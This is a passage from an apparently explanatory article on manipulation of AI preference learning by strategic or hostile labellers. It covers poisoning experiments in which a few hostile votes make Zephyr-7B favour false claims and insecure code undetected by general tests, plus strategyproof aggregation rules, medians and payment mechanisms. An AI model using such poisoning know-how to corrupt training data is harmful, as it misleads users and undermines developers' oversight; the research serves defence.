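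The researchers simulated this with Zephyr-7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters. They trained it with KTO, a method that learns from separate votes instead of comparisons. Of the 2,000 training examples, 10 per cent were hostile and the rest came from an ordinary feedback dataset. One target was the false claim that an animal called a "wag" exists. In two-option questions, the model chose the false claim 5 per cent of the time before the attack and between 51 and 65 per cent afterwards, depending on how the user had worded the questions. Its score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60 per cent, so such a test would not have revealed the change.

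With false financial news, the share of false choices rose from an already high 34 per cent to about 81 per cent. In a further test, 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still produced false choices 73 per cent of the time. Hillel and colleagues conclude that the number of hostile votes matters more than their share.

The worked example suggests why. All the votes on wags were hostile, and adding ordinary votes on cooking or grammar doesn't outvote the attacker because those votes don't concern wags. A topic on which many honest users also vote should be harder to corrupt, but the experiments did not vary the number of honest votes on the targeted topic. They also did not test more than 100 ordinary examples for each hostile one, and a large company may have far more.

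The effect was much weaker when the model had to write its own answer. For the invented animal and the financial news, the model went back to its earlier answers in tests with up to 5,000 examples, even when 40 per cent were hostile. With 10,000 examples, half of them hostile, 16 per cent of its answers contained the false claims. An insecure coding habit was easier to implant. It appeared in 60 per cent of the model's programs after the standard attack with 200 hostile examples. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to reinforce something a model already does than to change what it has learned about the world.

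They repeated the experiment on the invented animal with DPO, turning the votes into comparisons, and describe the results as comparable. But the figures are much lower, at 11 per cent in two-option questions and 5 per cent in open-ended answers, so it is unclear how far the results for votes apply to comparisons.

### Corrupting only the rejections

None of these experiments corrupts only the rejections. Flipping a comparison necessarily falsifies both the approval and the rejection, and the simulated user in the voting experiment approved false statements and rejected true ones.

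The nearest test is in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence* (2025), which varied the rejected answers in DPO without modelling an adversary. Training produced a badly degraded model when the rejected answer was a noisy sample that differed from the preferred one by only a few edits. A method that chose rejected answers from a larger set, based on their probability under the model, kept its performance even when that set included the noisy samples. Poor rejections can therefore do serious harm even when the approved answers are good, at least in DPO, which learns only from the contrast between the two.

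Researchers could run a cleaner test with votes by training one system on honest up-votes alone, a second on those up-votes plus honest down-votes, and a third on those up-votes plus hostile down-votes. If the third system did worse than the first, discarding the down-votes would be better than training on them. A training method that gives up-votes and down-votes fixed weights doesn't discard hostile down-votes automatically.

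## How a labeller with a stake gains by misreporting

Suppose some of the people who label answers for the discussion site's assistant want it to favour short answers or mention their own products. These strategic labellers lie only when lying helps them get the result they want, whereas a saboteur wants the trained system to fail.

Error also has to be measured differently, because Meir, Procaccia and Rosenschein (2012), in *Algorithms for strategyproof classification*, assume no true rule behind the labels. Each labeller has an honest opinion of each item, and the best rule is the one that contradicts the fewest opinions in total. A lie does harm when it moves the learner away from that rule.

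### Accept everything or reject everything

The simplest case has only two possible rules. Meir and colleagues imagine a committee of teaching assistants at the Hebrew University deciding whether to continue a strike. Each member reports how many people in their department support it, and the committee follows the overall total. In the economics department, 60 per cent oppose the strike, but their representative reports that everyone does, to make the outcome the majority of the department wants more likely.

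The same thing can happen on the discussion site. Suppose the site must accept all posts with links or reject them all, and two moderators each label 100 such posts from their own sections. Moderator 1 would reject 60 of their 100, and moderator 2 would reject 30 of theirs. The site chooses the policy that contradicts the fewest labels.

| | Moderator 1 labels honestly | Moderator 1 rejects everything |
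|---|---|---|
| Rejections reported | 90 of 200 | 130 of 200 |
| Policy chosen | Accept all | Reject all |
| Moderator 1's honest opinions contradicted | 60 | 40 |
| Moderator 2's honest opinions contradicted | 30 | 70 |
| Total contradicted | 90 | 110 |

Moderator 1 adds 40 false rejections and so gets a policy that is wrong about 40 of their posts instead of 60, though 11 false rejections would have been enough. False approvals work the same way for a moderator who would approve most of their posts. A moderator with only one post can't gain, because their honest label already favours the policy they prefer as much as one label can.

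### What it costs to make honesty pay

Meir and colleagues remove the incentive by counting each moderator's whole batch as a vote for the policy that moderator prefers. Moderator 1's batch then counts as 100 rejections, whether it contains 60 or 100. A lie changes the count only if it reverses the batch's majority, and then it helps the policy the moderator likes less. The method is strategyproof even when groups of labellers coordinate their lies.

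However, the method ignores how divided each moderator's opinions are, so it sometimes picks the worse policy. Suppose it picks "accept all". The moderators who prefer that policy must hold at least half of the posts, and they approve at least half of their own. At least a quarter of all honest opinions are therefore approvals, so the chosen policy contradicts at most three quarters of all honest opinions. In the worst case, it makes three times as many errors as the better policy, so the method's approximation ratio is 3.

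No deterministic strategyproof method can guarantee a lower ratio. The proof compares three situations, shown here with 101 posts per moderator:

| Situation | Posts moderator 1 approves | Posts moderator 2 approves |
|---|---|---|
| I | 101 | 50 |
| II | 101 | 0 |
| III | 51 | 0 |

Moderator 2 prefers "reject all" in both I and II, and can make either situation look like the other. If the method chose different policies in the two, moderator 2 would always report the situation that leads to rejection. A strategyproof method must therefore choose the same policy in both. The same argument applies to moderator 1 in II and III, so all three situations must have the same outcome. If that outcome is "accept all", it contradicts 151 opinions in situation III, where "reject all" would contradict only 51. If it is "reject all", it contradicts 151 opinions in situation I, where "accept all" would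 contradict only 51. The ratio of 151 to 51 is 2.96, and it approaches 3 as the batches grow.

A randomised method can reduce the expected ratio to 2, again the best possible. It chooses each policy with probability proportional to the square of the number of posts held by moderators who prefer it. If those who prefer acceptance hold 60 per cent of the posts, the site accepts with probability 69 per cent. *Strategyproof Learning with Advice* (2024) adds an outside prediction of the right policy. One randomised method reduces the ratio to 1.5 when the prediction is correct, but guarantees only a ratio of 3 when it is wrong.

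### Many possible rules

Most learning problems have more than two rules to choose from. Meir and colleagues describe a company that trains a spam filter by asking its managers to label the same 1,000 emails. The head of research thinks that about 90 per cent of the sales department's messages are useless, and labels all of that department's messages as spam. The head of sales expects this and labels them all as work. Even if neither manager understands the learning algorithm well enough to lie effectively, their labels no longer match their opinions.

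With more than two candidate rules, the worst-case ratio of a deterministic strategyproof method grows at least in proportion to the number of labellers. Randomising helps much more in this case. A random dictatorship draws one labeller at random and uses the rule that best fits that person's labels. A labeller's report matters only if they are drawn, and an honest report then gives them the rule they like best.

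The damage from this is limited because all the managers label the same emails. Suppose the best compromise rule contradicts the head of research's labels on 100 emails. The head of research's favourite rule contradicts those labels on at most 100, so the two rules differ on at most 200 emails. Replacing the compromise with the favourite therefore adds at most 200 errors for any other manager. Averaged over all the possible dictators, the total number of errors is at most 3 − 2/n times the minimum for n equally important labellers, or 2.33 times for three. If each labeller has a candidate rule that fits their honest labels perfectly, the ratio falls to 2 − 2/n.

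*Tight bounds for strategyproof classification* shows that 3 − 2/n is the best possible guarantee. The proof uses a result from voting theory to show that any strategyproof method must pick a dictator at random, with fixed probabilities. For one class of rules, *An impossibility result for strongly group-strategyproof multi-winner approval-based voting* (2024) derives a further negative result for classification by treating each labeller's approvals as a ballot and the posts that the learned rule accepts as the elected committee.

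These guarantees assume that labellers care only about the labelled items. If the items are a sample from a larger stream, exact strategyproofness is almost impossible to achieve. A moderator who would reject 60 per cent of all link posts might receive a sample in which they would reject only 45 per cent. Honest labels would then count as a vote for "accept all", so the moderator could gain by lying. Meir and colleagues handle this by assuming, for example, that labellers don't lie if the gain is below some small threshold. Their randomised methods then have nearly the same guarantees on large samples.

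### Inventing a dislike

Classification labels record only a verdict, but feedback on an AI system's answers often also conveys how strongly a person prefers one answer to another, which creates another way to exaggerate. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) gives an example with ratings from 0 to 10. Two evaluators give an answer a 6, and a third thinks it deserves a 3. If the third evaluator reports honestly, the average is 5. Reporting 0 instead lowers the average to 4, closer to the 3 they consider right.

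Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study this problem for preference comparisons. In their model, k labellers each compare a fixed set of pairs of outputs. Known features describe each output, and a labeller's reward for it is a weighted sum of those features. The weights make up the labeller's reward vector. An honest labeller chooses between two outputs with the Bradley–Terry probabilities that their true reward vector implies. A strategic labeller picks a false reward vector and answers all the comparisons as if it were true. Strategic labellers can't alter the outputs, and they care about what the trained system does, not about the reward model's scores. The designer wants the highest average reward across all labellers.

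Suppose the assistant can give answer a or answer b to a question, and each answer has two features, brevity and the use of sources. Answer a has features (1/2, 1/2). Answer b is shorter but cites nothing, so its features are (3/4, 0). Labeller 1 cares only about brevity and has the reward vector (1, 0), while labeller 2 cares only about sources and has (0, 1). Labeller 1 pretends to dislike sources by reporting (1, −1).

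| | Answer a | Answer b | Answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1's true reward | 1/2 | 3/4 | |
| Labeller 2's true reward | 1/2 | 0 | |
| Total with honest reports | 1 | 3/4 | a |
| Reward that labeller 1 reports | 0 | 3/4 | |
| Total after the lie | 1/2 | 3/4 | b |

The lie raises labeller 1's true payoff from 1/2 to 3/4 and reduces labeller 2's from 1/2 to 0. Labeller 1 does not dislike sources, but rejecting them makes answer a look worse.

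Individual labels would not reveal the misreporting. When labeller 1 compares a with b, they would choose b 56 per cent of the time if honest and 68 per cent if misreporting. Both rates fit labeller 1's real preference for b. The misreporting is clearer when two answers are equally brief and one scores a full point higher on sources. If honest, labeller 1 would choose each half the time, but if misreporting, they would reject the better-sourced answer 73 per cent of the time. However, another labeller might honestly have that preference.

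Labeller 1 could also overstate their real interest in brevity, but they would have to more than double it, whereas an invented dislike of just over 1/2 is enough. Capping the length of each reported reward vector at 1 doesn't solve the problem, because labeller 1 can report (0.6, −0.8) and b still wins by 0.45 to 0.40. If labeller 2 retaliates against the original lie by reporting (−1, 1), the two answers have equal totals, and no one can tell from the reports that a is better for the group.

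Designers sometimes try to protect minorities by choosing the output that is best for the worst-off labeller, as MaxMin-RLHF does. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that labellers can manipulate this too, by appearing worse off than they are. In this example, the answers and labeller 1 are the same as before, but labeller 2 cares equally about both features, with the vector (1/2, 1/2). With honest reports, answer a gives each labeller 1/2, while b gives labeller 2 only 3/8, so the method chooses a. If labeller 1 again reports (1, −1), they appear to get nothing from a, so the method chooses b and labeller 1's true payoff rises to 3/4.

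### How much damage one labeller can do

In the first example, the lie reduced the group's total reward by a quarter. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that one strategic labeller can eliminate almost all of it (Proposition 3.4). They consider Pessimistic Social Welfare, which chooses the output with the highest total reward after allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. With enough data, this is the output with the highest total reported reward.

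Their construction has three features, and no labeller cares about the third. In an example with eleven labellers, ten care only about the first feature, each with a weight of 0.1, and labeller 1 cares only about the second, with a weight of 1. Answer a has 0.9999 of the first feature and none of the others. Answer b has 0.01 of the second feature and 0.99995 of the third. Honest reports give a total of 0.9999 for a and 0.01 for b. If labeller 1 instead claims to care only about the third feature, with a weight of 1, the reported total for b rises to 0.99995, just above the total for a, and the method chooses b. Labeller 1 gains 0.01, and the other ten together lose 0.9999.

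Labeller 1 misreports only to gain the extra 0.01, and the harm is a by-product. A saboteur could do the same damage deliberately, but this small selfish gain is enough of a motive.

This worst case depends on the ten honest labellers having preferences so mild that together they count for no more than labeller 1. If each of them cared about the first feature with a weight of 1, the total for a would be about 10, and no single report of length 1 could outweigh it. The result therefore matters for groups in which many people care a little and one person claims to care a lot. A designer who sees only comparisons cannot easily tell whether that claim is true.

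### Why strategyproof methods lose so much in the worst case

Strategyproof methods avoid these problems, but Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that in the worst case any such method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, where k is the number of labellers. That limit is 20 per cent for five labellers and 0.1 per cent for a thousand, however much data the method has.

The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which Allan Gibbard published in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975. It applies to voting rules that choose a single winner from the voters' rankings. If voters may have any ranking and at least three candidates can win, the only strategyproof rule that doesn't use chance is a dictatorship, in which the same voter's favourite always wins.

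To apply the theorem, Kleine Buening and colleagues treat an election as a preference learning problem in which the voters are labellers and the candidates are outputs. Every output has its own feature, so a reward vector can assign any reward to any output and therefore express any ranking. A labeller's reward is 1 for their first choice, slightly less than 1 for their second choice and almost 0 for the rest. A learning method that chooses an output in this setting also works as a voting rule. If no labeller can gain by reporting a false reward vector, no voter can gain by reporting a false ranking.

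The learning method must therefore either obey one labeller or never choose more than two different outputs. Both can be disastrous:

- Suppose the method obeys labeller 1, whose first choice is output a and whose second choice is output b. The other four labellers rank b first and a last. The method chooses a, for a total reward of about 1, although b would give a total of almost 5.
- Suppose the method only ever chooses between two outputs. If every labeller ranks both of them near the bottom, the total reward is close to 0.

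Drawing the dictator at random doesn't remove the problem. Suppose five labellers each have a different favourite that the others rank low, but all share the same second choice. The second choice would give a total of almost 5, but a random dictator always picks someone's favourite, for a total of about 1. The classification result had a much better ratio, below 3, because every labeller judged the same items and counted errors in the same way. A rule that suited one labeller therefore couldn't be arbitrarily bad for a group that a compromise would have suited well. Rewards in preference learning need not have this structure.

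For methods that use chance in other ways, the proof relies on Gibbard's later theorem on voting rules with lotteries. This step is less secure, because the theorem covers only rules based on rankings, while a reward vector also shows how strong each preference is. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, note that nobody has yet found an explicit description of all the strategyproof rules for people who judge lotteries by expected reward.

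The theorem also depends on several assumptions that a designer might be able to avoid. It requires honesty to be exactly, not just approximately, each labeller's best policy, whatever the others report. It also assumes that the designer can't pay people for honest reports and that every ranking of the outputs is possible. Real systems have far more possible outputs than features, so many rankings can't occur. If brevity were the only feature, for example, nobody could rank a medium-length answer first. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that this restriction allows more strategyproof rules than Gibbard's theorem does, such as settling each question by a separate vote. The median method in the next section also relies on such a restriction.

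More strategyproof rules do not guarantee good results. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that even with these restricted preferences, a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small share of the best possible welfare. This happens when a few people care strongly about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. They then tested the rule on four datasets of real choices, covering kidney allocation, food donations, language model answers and the trolley problem, in which people decide whom a vehicle should hit. That pattern did not generally arise, and the rule lost only a limited share of the achievable welfare.

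### The voting rule inside a reward model

Most developers pool everyone's comparisons and fit one reward model, without choosing a voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this procedure ranks outputs by their Borda count. An output's Borda count is the probability that a randomly chosen labeller prefers it to a randomly chosen alternative.

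Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, prove that ranking outputs by their best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores is the same as ranking them by win rate, as the Borda count does. At the best fit, each output's predicted win rate equals its recorded win rate, because if the prediction were too low, raising the output's score would improve the fit. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the two rankings agree. The result assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every output. A real reward model sees few of the possible pairs and has to generalise, so it matches the Borda count only roughly.

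Voting theorists have long known that people can manipulate the Borda count. Suppose five labellers compare every pair of four answers. Three rank the answers A, B, C, D, and the other two rank them B, A, C, D. One of the two who prefer B then reports B, C, D, A instead.

| Answer | Comparisons won, honest reports | Comparisons won, after one false report |
|---|---|---|
| A | 13 of 15 | 11 of 15 |
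| B | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 |
| C | 5 of 15 | 6 of 15 |
| D | 0 of 15 | 1 of 15 |

The labeller rejects A twice in favour of answers that they consider worse, and this moves B into first place, even though three of the five labellers still prefer A to B. B already won all of this labeller's comparisons, so the whole gain comes from falsely rejecting A, B's closest rival.

Some developers first reduce the labels for each pair to a majority verdict. According to Halpern and colleagues, this turns the method into the Copeland rule, which ranks outputs by the number of majority contests they win. In the example, A still wins all three of its contests after the lie, so the lie fails. But the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem also applies to the Copeland rule, so other lies can succeed.

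People may also misreport because an honest comparison can't show how much something matters to them. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises school students about college. Most of its users come from well-off families and slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students in the United States. For the minority who need the grant, the information may determine whether they can afford college. Each comparison counts the same however strong the preference, so the reward model learns to leave the grant out. A low-income student could raise the grant's Borda count by claiming to prefer it even to information they find more useful. This false report might bring the chatbot closer to what is best for the students as a whole.

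### When exaggeration always pays

To manipulate the Borda count, a labeller needs some idea of how the others will vote. In the example, the false report works because A and B are close. If C had been nearly as popular as B, the lie could have made C win. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment* notes that people who know little about the other votes may have less reason to lie, although a designer can't count on their ignorance.

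Wojtowicz and colleagues found a manipulation that requires no such knowledge. They consider a system that chooses between two answers with the Bradley–Terry probabilities from its reward model, and that faces the same mix of questions in use as in training. The effect on the labellers' welfare is the same as if the system picked a labeller at random for each question and copied that person's choice. Suppose one of ten labellers prefers short answers by one point and so, when answering honestly, chooses them 73 per cent of the time. If this labeller always chooses the short answer instead, the system gives short answers 2.7 percentage points more often. The labeller gains whatever the other nine do, and gains more by exaggerating more.

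It is debatable whether this is a lie, since the labeller always picks the answer they prefer. It counts as one in the model because honest labellers are supposed to choose less consistently when their preference is slight. If everyone always picks their preferred answer, nobody can exaggerate, and Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that pooled training is then strategyproof.

This differs from the Borda example, in which the labellers were perfectly consistent but one still gained by lying. The results differ because the two systems use the scores differently. Wojtowicz and colleagues' system gives each answer in proportion to its support, so every vote has a small effect. The Borda system always gives the top answer, so a few votes can completely change its output. Training a system harder to maximise its reward brings it closer to always giving the top answer.

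### Do real labellers do this?

The theory shows when labellers would gain by lying, but there is little evidence about how often people who label data for AI systems do this. The nearest behavioural evidence comes from music recommendations. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 people use a custom-built music player. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and varied the description participants received of how the algorithm learned their tastes. Participants who were told that it relied mainly on "likes" and "dislikes" used these buttons 1.9 times as much as those who were told that it relied mainly on listening time. Participants who expected recommendations also behaved differently from those who did not.

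In a survey after the experiment, nearly half of the participants said they adapt their behaviour to influence the algorithms on real platforms. Some ignore songs or videos they like, because they don't want too many similar ones. This is similar to the invented dislike, but they withhold an approval instead of making a false rejection.

These results show that ordinary people think about what an algorithm will do with their feedback, but not that annotators mislead reward models. The participants were shaping their own recommendations, and someone who presses "like" more often may simply be helping the algorithm learn their real tastes. A paid annotator is one of many people who influence a system they may never use, and so has much less to gain from lying. Users who vote on the answers of a chatbot they rely on, or businesses that want the chatbot to recommend them, have more at stake.

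Annotators sometimes act in their own interest in other ways. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) describes an experiment in which people checking labels suggested by an AI system showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors than they should have, which saved them work. Bonus payments for the best performers made no meaningful difference. The purpose of this misreporting is to finish sooner, so the annotators did not need to care what the system would learn.

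The better-documented problem is that many labels don't express a settled preference. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often answer without having an opinion, or form one on the spot. Removing the least consistent annotators from the data changed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Most of Wu's volunteers failed to notice when the page swapped their choices, which is a further reason to doubt that the typical annotator is misreporting strategically.

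Careless answers also make strategic ones harder to find. Ghafouri and colleagues found that the inconsistencies are biased in particular directions instead of cancelling out, so biased labels alone don't show that annotators are being strategic. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to vary what annotators stand to gain while keeping the task the same, as Cen and colleagues did with the promise of recommendations.

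## Rules that make honest preference reports worthwhile

Labellers can gain by inventing a dislike because the site adds up the rewards they report, so a more extreme report has more influence. A designer can combine the reports without regard to how extreme they are, charge people for their influence, or give more weight or pay to labellers whose answers prove accurate. These remedies rely on different assumptions about what labellers want, and some of them don't stop a saboteur.

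### Medians

Suppose three labellers tell the site how much they value jokes in the assistant's answers, and their weights are +0.2, +0.5 and −0.3. The average is +0.13, so the assistant should joke. If the third labeller reports −10 instead of −0.3, the average falls to −3.1 and the jokes stop. The median, or middle report, is +0.2 in both cases. The third labeller's report is already below the median, and lowering it further doesn't change which report is in the middle. They could move the median only by reporting more than +0.2, which would raise it.

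Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median is strategyproof when each person has one ideal value and likes other values less the further they are from it. Kleine Buening and colleagues adapt the idea to preference comparisons, where the site has to estimate each labeller's weights from their choices. Their Pessimistic Median algorithm works as follows:

1. For each labeller, it finds the weights that make that person's recorded choices most probable under the Bradley–Terry formula.
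2. It draws a confidence set around each estimate, which very probably contains the weights behind the labeller's answers. The set shrinks as the labeller makes more comparisons.
3. It picks one set of weights from each confidence set and takes the median for each feature separately. Repeating this for every possible pick gives all the medians that fit the data.
4. It scores each policy by its average reward under the least favourable of these medians.
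5. It chooses the policy with the highest score.

In the example, suppose the policy can set the level of joking anywhere from −1 (none) to +1 (constant). If each estimate has a margin of 0.1 either way, the median could be anything from +0.1 to +0.3. Joking is good even in the worst case, so the algorithm chooses +1. If the margin is 0.3, the median could be anything from −0.1 to +0.5. Joking could then be bad, so the algorithm chooses 0 to be safe.

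This caution gives labellers a small reason to exaggerate. With the wider margin, the labeller whose true weight is +0.2 could answer as if it were +0.5. The lowest possible median would then be +0.2, and the algorithm would choose +1. The lie gains this labeller 0.2 and also helps the group, whose true weights add up to +0.4. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that, in general, a labeller may gain by overstating a real like or dislike but not by claiming the opposite, and that such overstatement doesn't worsen their bound on the group's loss.

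### How much a lie can gain, and how much the group can lose

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a labeller can gain at most on the order of κ√(d/n) by lying, whatever the others report. Here d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons the labeller makes, and κ measures how poorly those comparisons cover the possible policies. Specifically, κ is the largest value of √(zᵀΣ⁻¹z) over all policies, where z is the average feature vector of a policy's outputs. The matrix Σ is the average of xxᵀ over the comparisons, where x is the difference in features between the two answers.

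If there is only one feature, ranging from −1 to +1, and the two answers differ by one point on it in every comparison, κ is 1. If they differ in only 1 per cent of comparisons, κ is 10, and the labeller must make 100 times as many comparisons for the same guarantee. The bound also contains a constant that grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. If rewards range from −5 to +5, this constant includes a factor of about 150.

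A guarantee about the group's welfare usually needs data that cover only the best policy, but a guarantee about lying needs data that cover every policy, because it must hold whatever the other labellers report, and their reports could lead the algorithm to any policy. If the designer assumes the others are honest, the data need to cover only the policy that honest reports produce. A labeller can't affect κ as long as the site chooses the pairs, but users who choose their own questions could.

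If everyone reports honestly, the theorem bounds how far the learned policy's average reward can fall below the best policy's. The bound is on the order of √(d/k) + k√(d/n), where k is the number of labellers, and the second term also has a factor for how well the data cover the best policy. The first term is meant to account for the difference between the median and the average, and the second for errors in the estimates.

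The second term grows with the number of labellers. Ignoring constants and the coverage factor, the first term is 0.1 with ten features and 1,000 labellers, but the second falls to 0.1 only if each labeller makes a billion comparisons. The proof adds up the possible errors of all k labellers, so the real loss may be much smaller than the bound. Kleine Buening and colleagues did not test the algorithm experimentally.

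The welfare theorem doesn't cover saboteurs, but the median gives some protection against them. If the estimates are accurate and 100 honest labellers are split 60 to 40 in favour of jokes, 21 saboteurs can reverse the result. If the honest labellers are unanimous, reversing the result takes 101. Exaggeration doesn't help the saboteurs, but extra accounts do, because each account counts as one labeller.

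### Features that the system can set independently

In the proof that strategyproof methods can achieve at most 1/k of the best possible welfare, every output has its own feature, so choosing more of one feature means choosing less of the others. Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the possible policies form a box (a hyperrectangle), so the system can set each feature to any level in its range regardless of the others.

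With accurate estimates, the algorithm then holds a separate majority vote on each feature. It sets the feature to its maximum if the median weight is positive and to its minimum if negative. Each vote is between two options, so labellers can't gain by lying. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't apply, because some rankings of the outputs can't occur. For example, someone whose favourite answer has both jokes and sources must rank an answer with neither last.

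The assumption is often unrealistic. Sources make an answer longer, so the system can't set brevity and sourcing independently. Take the two answers from the previous section, a with features (1/2, 1/2) for brevity and sources, and b with (3/4, 0). Suppose three labellers have these weights:

| | Brevity | Sources | True reward from a | True reward from b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeller 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
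| Labeller 2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Labeller 3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Median if all are honest | 0.6 | 0.4 | | |
| Median if labeller 1 claims not to care about sources | 0.6 | 0.1 | | |

Under the honest medians, a scores 0.50 and b scores 0.45, so the algorithm chooses a. After labeller 1 lies, a scores 0.35 and b still scores 0.45, so the algorithm chooses b, which labeller 1 prefers, and the group's total reward falls from 1.80 to 1.65. The box assumption would require an answer with features (3/4, 1/2), as brief as b and as well sourced as a. All three labellers would like that answer best, so none would have a reason to lie.

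A designer could make the assumption more plausible by choosing features that the system can vary separately, such as tone and spelling. But the conflicts that most tempt people to lie often come from trade-offs, which the assumption rules out.

### When the median and the average disagree

Even if the features are independent, the median may not reflect a minority's strong views. Suppose 60 per cent of labellers slightly like jokes in answers about illness, with a weight of +0.1, and 40 per cent strongly object, with a weight of −1. The median is +0.1, so the algorithm chooses the policy that jokes as much as possible. The average weight is 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 1 = −0.34, so this policy gives labellers an average reward of −0.34, while a policy without jokes would give them +0.34.

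This contradicts the claim that the algorithm approaches the best policy as the numbers of labellers and comparisons grow. The claim relies on Lemma A.2, which states that the median and the average of the labellers' weights converge as more labellers join. In the example they stay 0.44 apart. If the site draws its labellers at random from this population, the chance that the median is +0.1 is about 75 per cent with 11 labellers and 98 per cent with 101, so adding labellers makes the wrong choice more likely.

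The proof of the lemma assumes that few labellers have weights well above the average, but in the example 60 per cent have weights 0.44 above it. The lemma is true for symmetric populations, in which the median and the average are equal. With unlimited data and independent features, the algorithm needs only the weaker condition that the population's median and average weights have the same sign for each feature. Kleine Buening and colleagues repeat the claim of convergence in the abstract of their NeurIPS 2025 version, where they mention only coverage as a condition.

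The error in the lemma doesn't affect the bound on lying. The median resists exaggeration because it doesn't depend on how far a report is from the middle, so a sincere weight of −1 has the same effect as a weight of −0.1 exaggerated to −1. To take the strength of the minority's rejection into account, the site would need some evidence that the rejection is sincere.

### Charging for influence

Willingness to pay can provide such evidence. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024), the labellers are groups of customers, such as hospitals or company departments, that share one fine-tuned language model. Each group reports its size and its own reward model. The provider trains the shared model to maximise the total reward, weighted by group size, minus a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Each group wants to maximise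 its members' reward minus what it pays.

Without payments, a group rarely does best by reporting its preferences honestly. If it likes some outputs more than others but gives every output a positive reward, it can always gain by understating its reward for the output it likes least. This works whatever the other groups report, because training then shifts probability towards outputs the group prefers.

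Sun and colleagues remove the incentive to misreport with a version of the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) payment, which charges each participant for the loss their participation causes the others. The table applies this payment to the two-labeller example from the previous section, leaving out the training penalty. Labeller 1 cares only about brevity and labeller 2 only about sources.

| | Labeller 1 is honest | Labeller 1 claims to dislike sources |
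|---|---|---|
| Answer chosen | a | b |
| Labeller 1's true reward | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Labeller 2's reward | 1/2 | 0 |
| Labeller 2's reward if labeller 1 took no part | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Labeller 1's payment | 0 | 1/2 |
| Labeller 1's reward minus payment | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The payment makes each participant's net result equal to the group's total reward minus an amount the participant can't influence. Each participant therefore does best when the provider maximises the true total, and honest reporting lets the provider do that. Honest participants also never end up worse off than if they had stayed out.

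Payments also solve the problem of jokes about illness, provided that people can express their preferences in money. In a group of ten, the weights add to 6 × 0.1 − 4 × 1 = −3.4, so the system stops joking. Nobody pays, because no single labeller changes the result. If one of the six who like jokes exaggerated enough to bring them back, that labeller would gain 0.2 and pay 7. However, willingness to pay also depends on wealth, so the low-income students who most need information about the Pell Grant might be the least able to pay for it.

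Charging hired annotators seems odder than charging customers, but the site could pay every annotator the same wage and subtract the charge from it. The wage wouldn't affect the incentives, because an amount that doesn't depend on a person's own report doesn't change which report is best for them. Sun and colleagues prove that, for common training penalties, any two payment rules that make honest reporting the best choice can differ only by such amounts.

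Small errors in the reward models create only a small incentive to lie. If noise changes each score by at most 0.01, a group of five people can gain at most 0.1 by lying about its preferences. The rule's main drawback is the computing it requires, because finding each group's charge means training another model without that group. The provider can save time by comparing the final model with versions saved during its training, but the rule is then no longer exactly strategyproof. Stopping the extra training runs early instead keeps the rule strategyproof, but the provider may end up owing some groups money.

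Sun and colleagues tested the rule with Llama-2 7B and two simulated groups. In one test, the groups valued harmlessness and humour respectively, and in the other, faithful summaries and good summaries in general. A group could overstate its size or subtract part of the other group's preferences from its own report. Both lies gave the group a model it liked better, but once payments were counted, the group did best by reporting honestly in every case. The provider chose from a limited set of blended models, and the tests covered only these two kinds of lie.

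The payment deters a selfish labeller from doing great damage for a tiny gain. In the previous section's example with eleven labellers, labeller 1 would have to pay 0.9999 for a gain of 0.01. A saboteur who values the damage at least that much will still pay. Two saboteurs working together may pay nothing. Suppose a twelfth labeller joins labeller 1 in claiming to care only about the third feature. Either claim alone is enough to make the bad answer win, so neither labeller changes the result and neither is charged.

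### Auctions for a chatbot's replies

*Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising* (Soumalias, Curry and Seuken, 2024) presents an auction called MOSAIC, in which advertisers pay to influence a chatbot's replies. For example, if a user asks how to learn a musical instrument online, a company that sells lessons and another that sells instruments would both like the reply to mention them.

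The chatbot's operator generates several candidate replies, and each advertiser scores them. The operator then picks one at random, favouring replies that have high total scores and that the ordinary chatbot would be likely to give. Lowering a setting, τ, gives the advertisers' scores more weight.

VCG payments don't suit this auction because they guarantee honesty only if the operator finds the exact optimum, which would take far too much computing. Soumalias and colleagues instead use payments that Jean-Charles Rochet described in 1987. With these, each advertiser does best on average by scoring honestly, even when there are only a few candidate replies. With more candidates, the choice of reply approaches the optimum. Advertisers nearly always gain by taking part, but the auction doesn't guarantee a gain for every reply.

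The user doesn't bid in the auction, so only the preference for replies close to the ordinary chatbot's protects the user's interests. A saboteur with enough money could still buy misleading replies. An advertiser could also honestly give low scores to replies that mention a competitor, and the auction would count this rejection like any other preference.

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) proposes a mechanism for labellers who report probabilities instead of choices and may misreport them to sway the result. The mechanism makes truthful reports worthwhile and combines them to maximise a measure of social welfare.

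### Giving accurate labellers more weight

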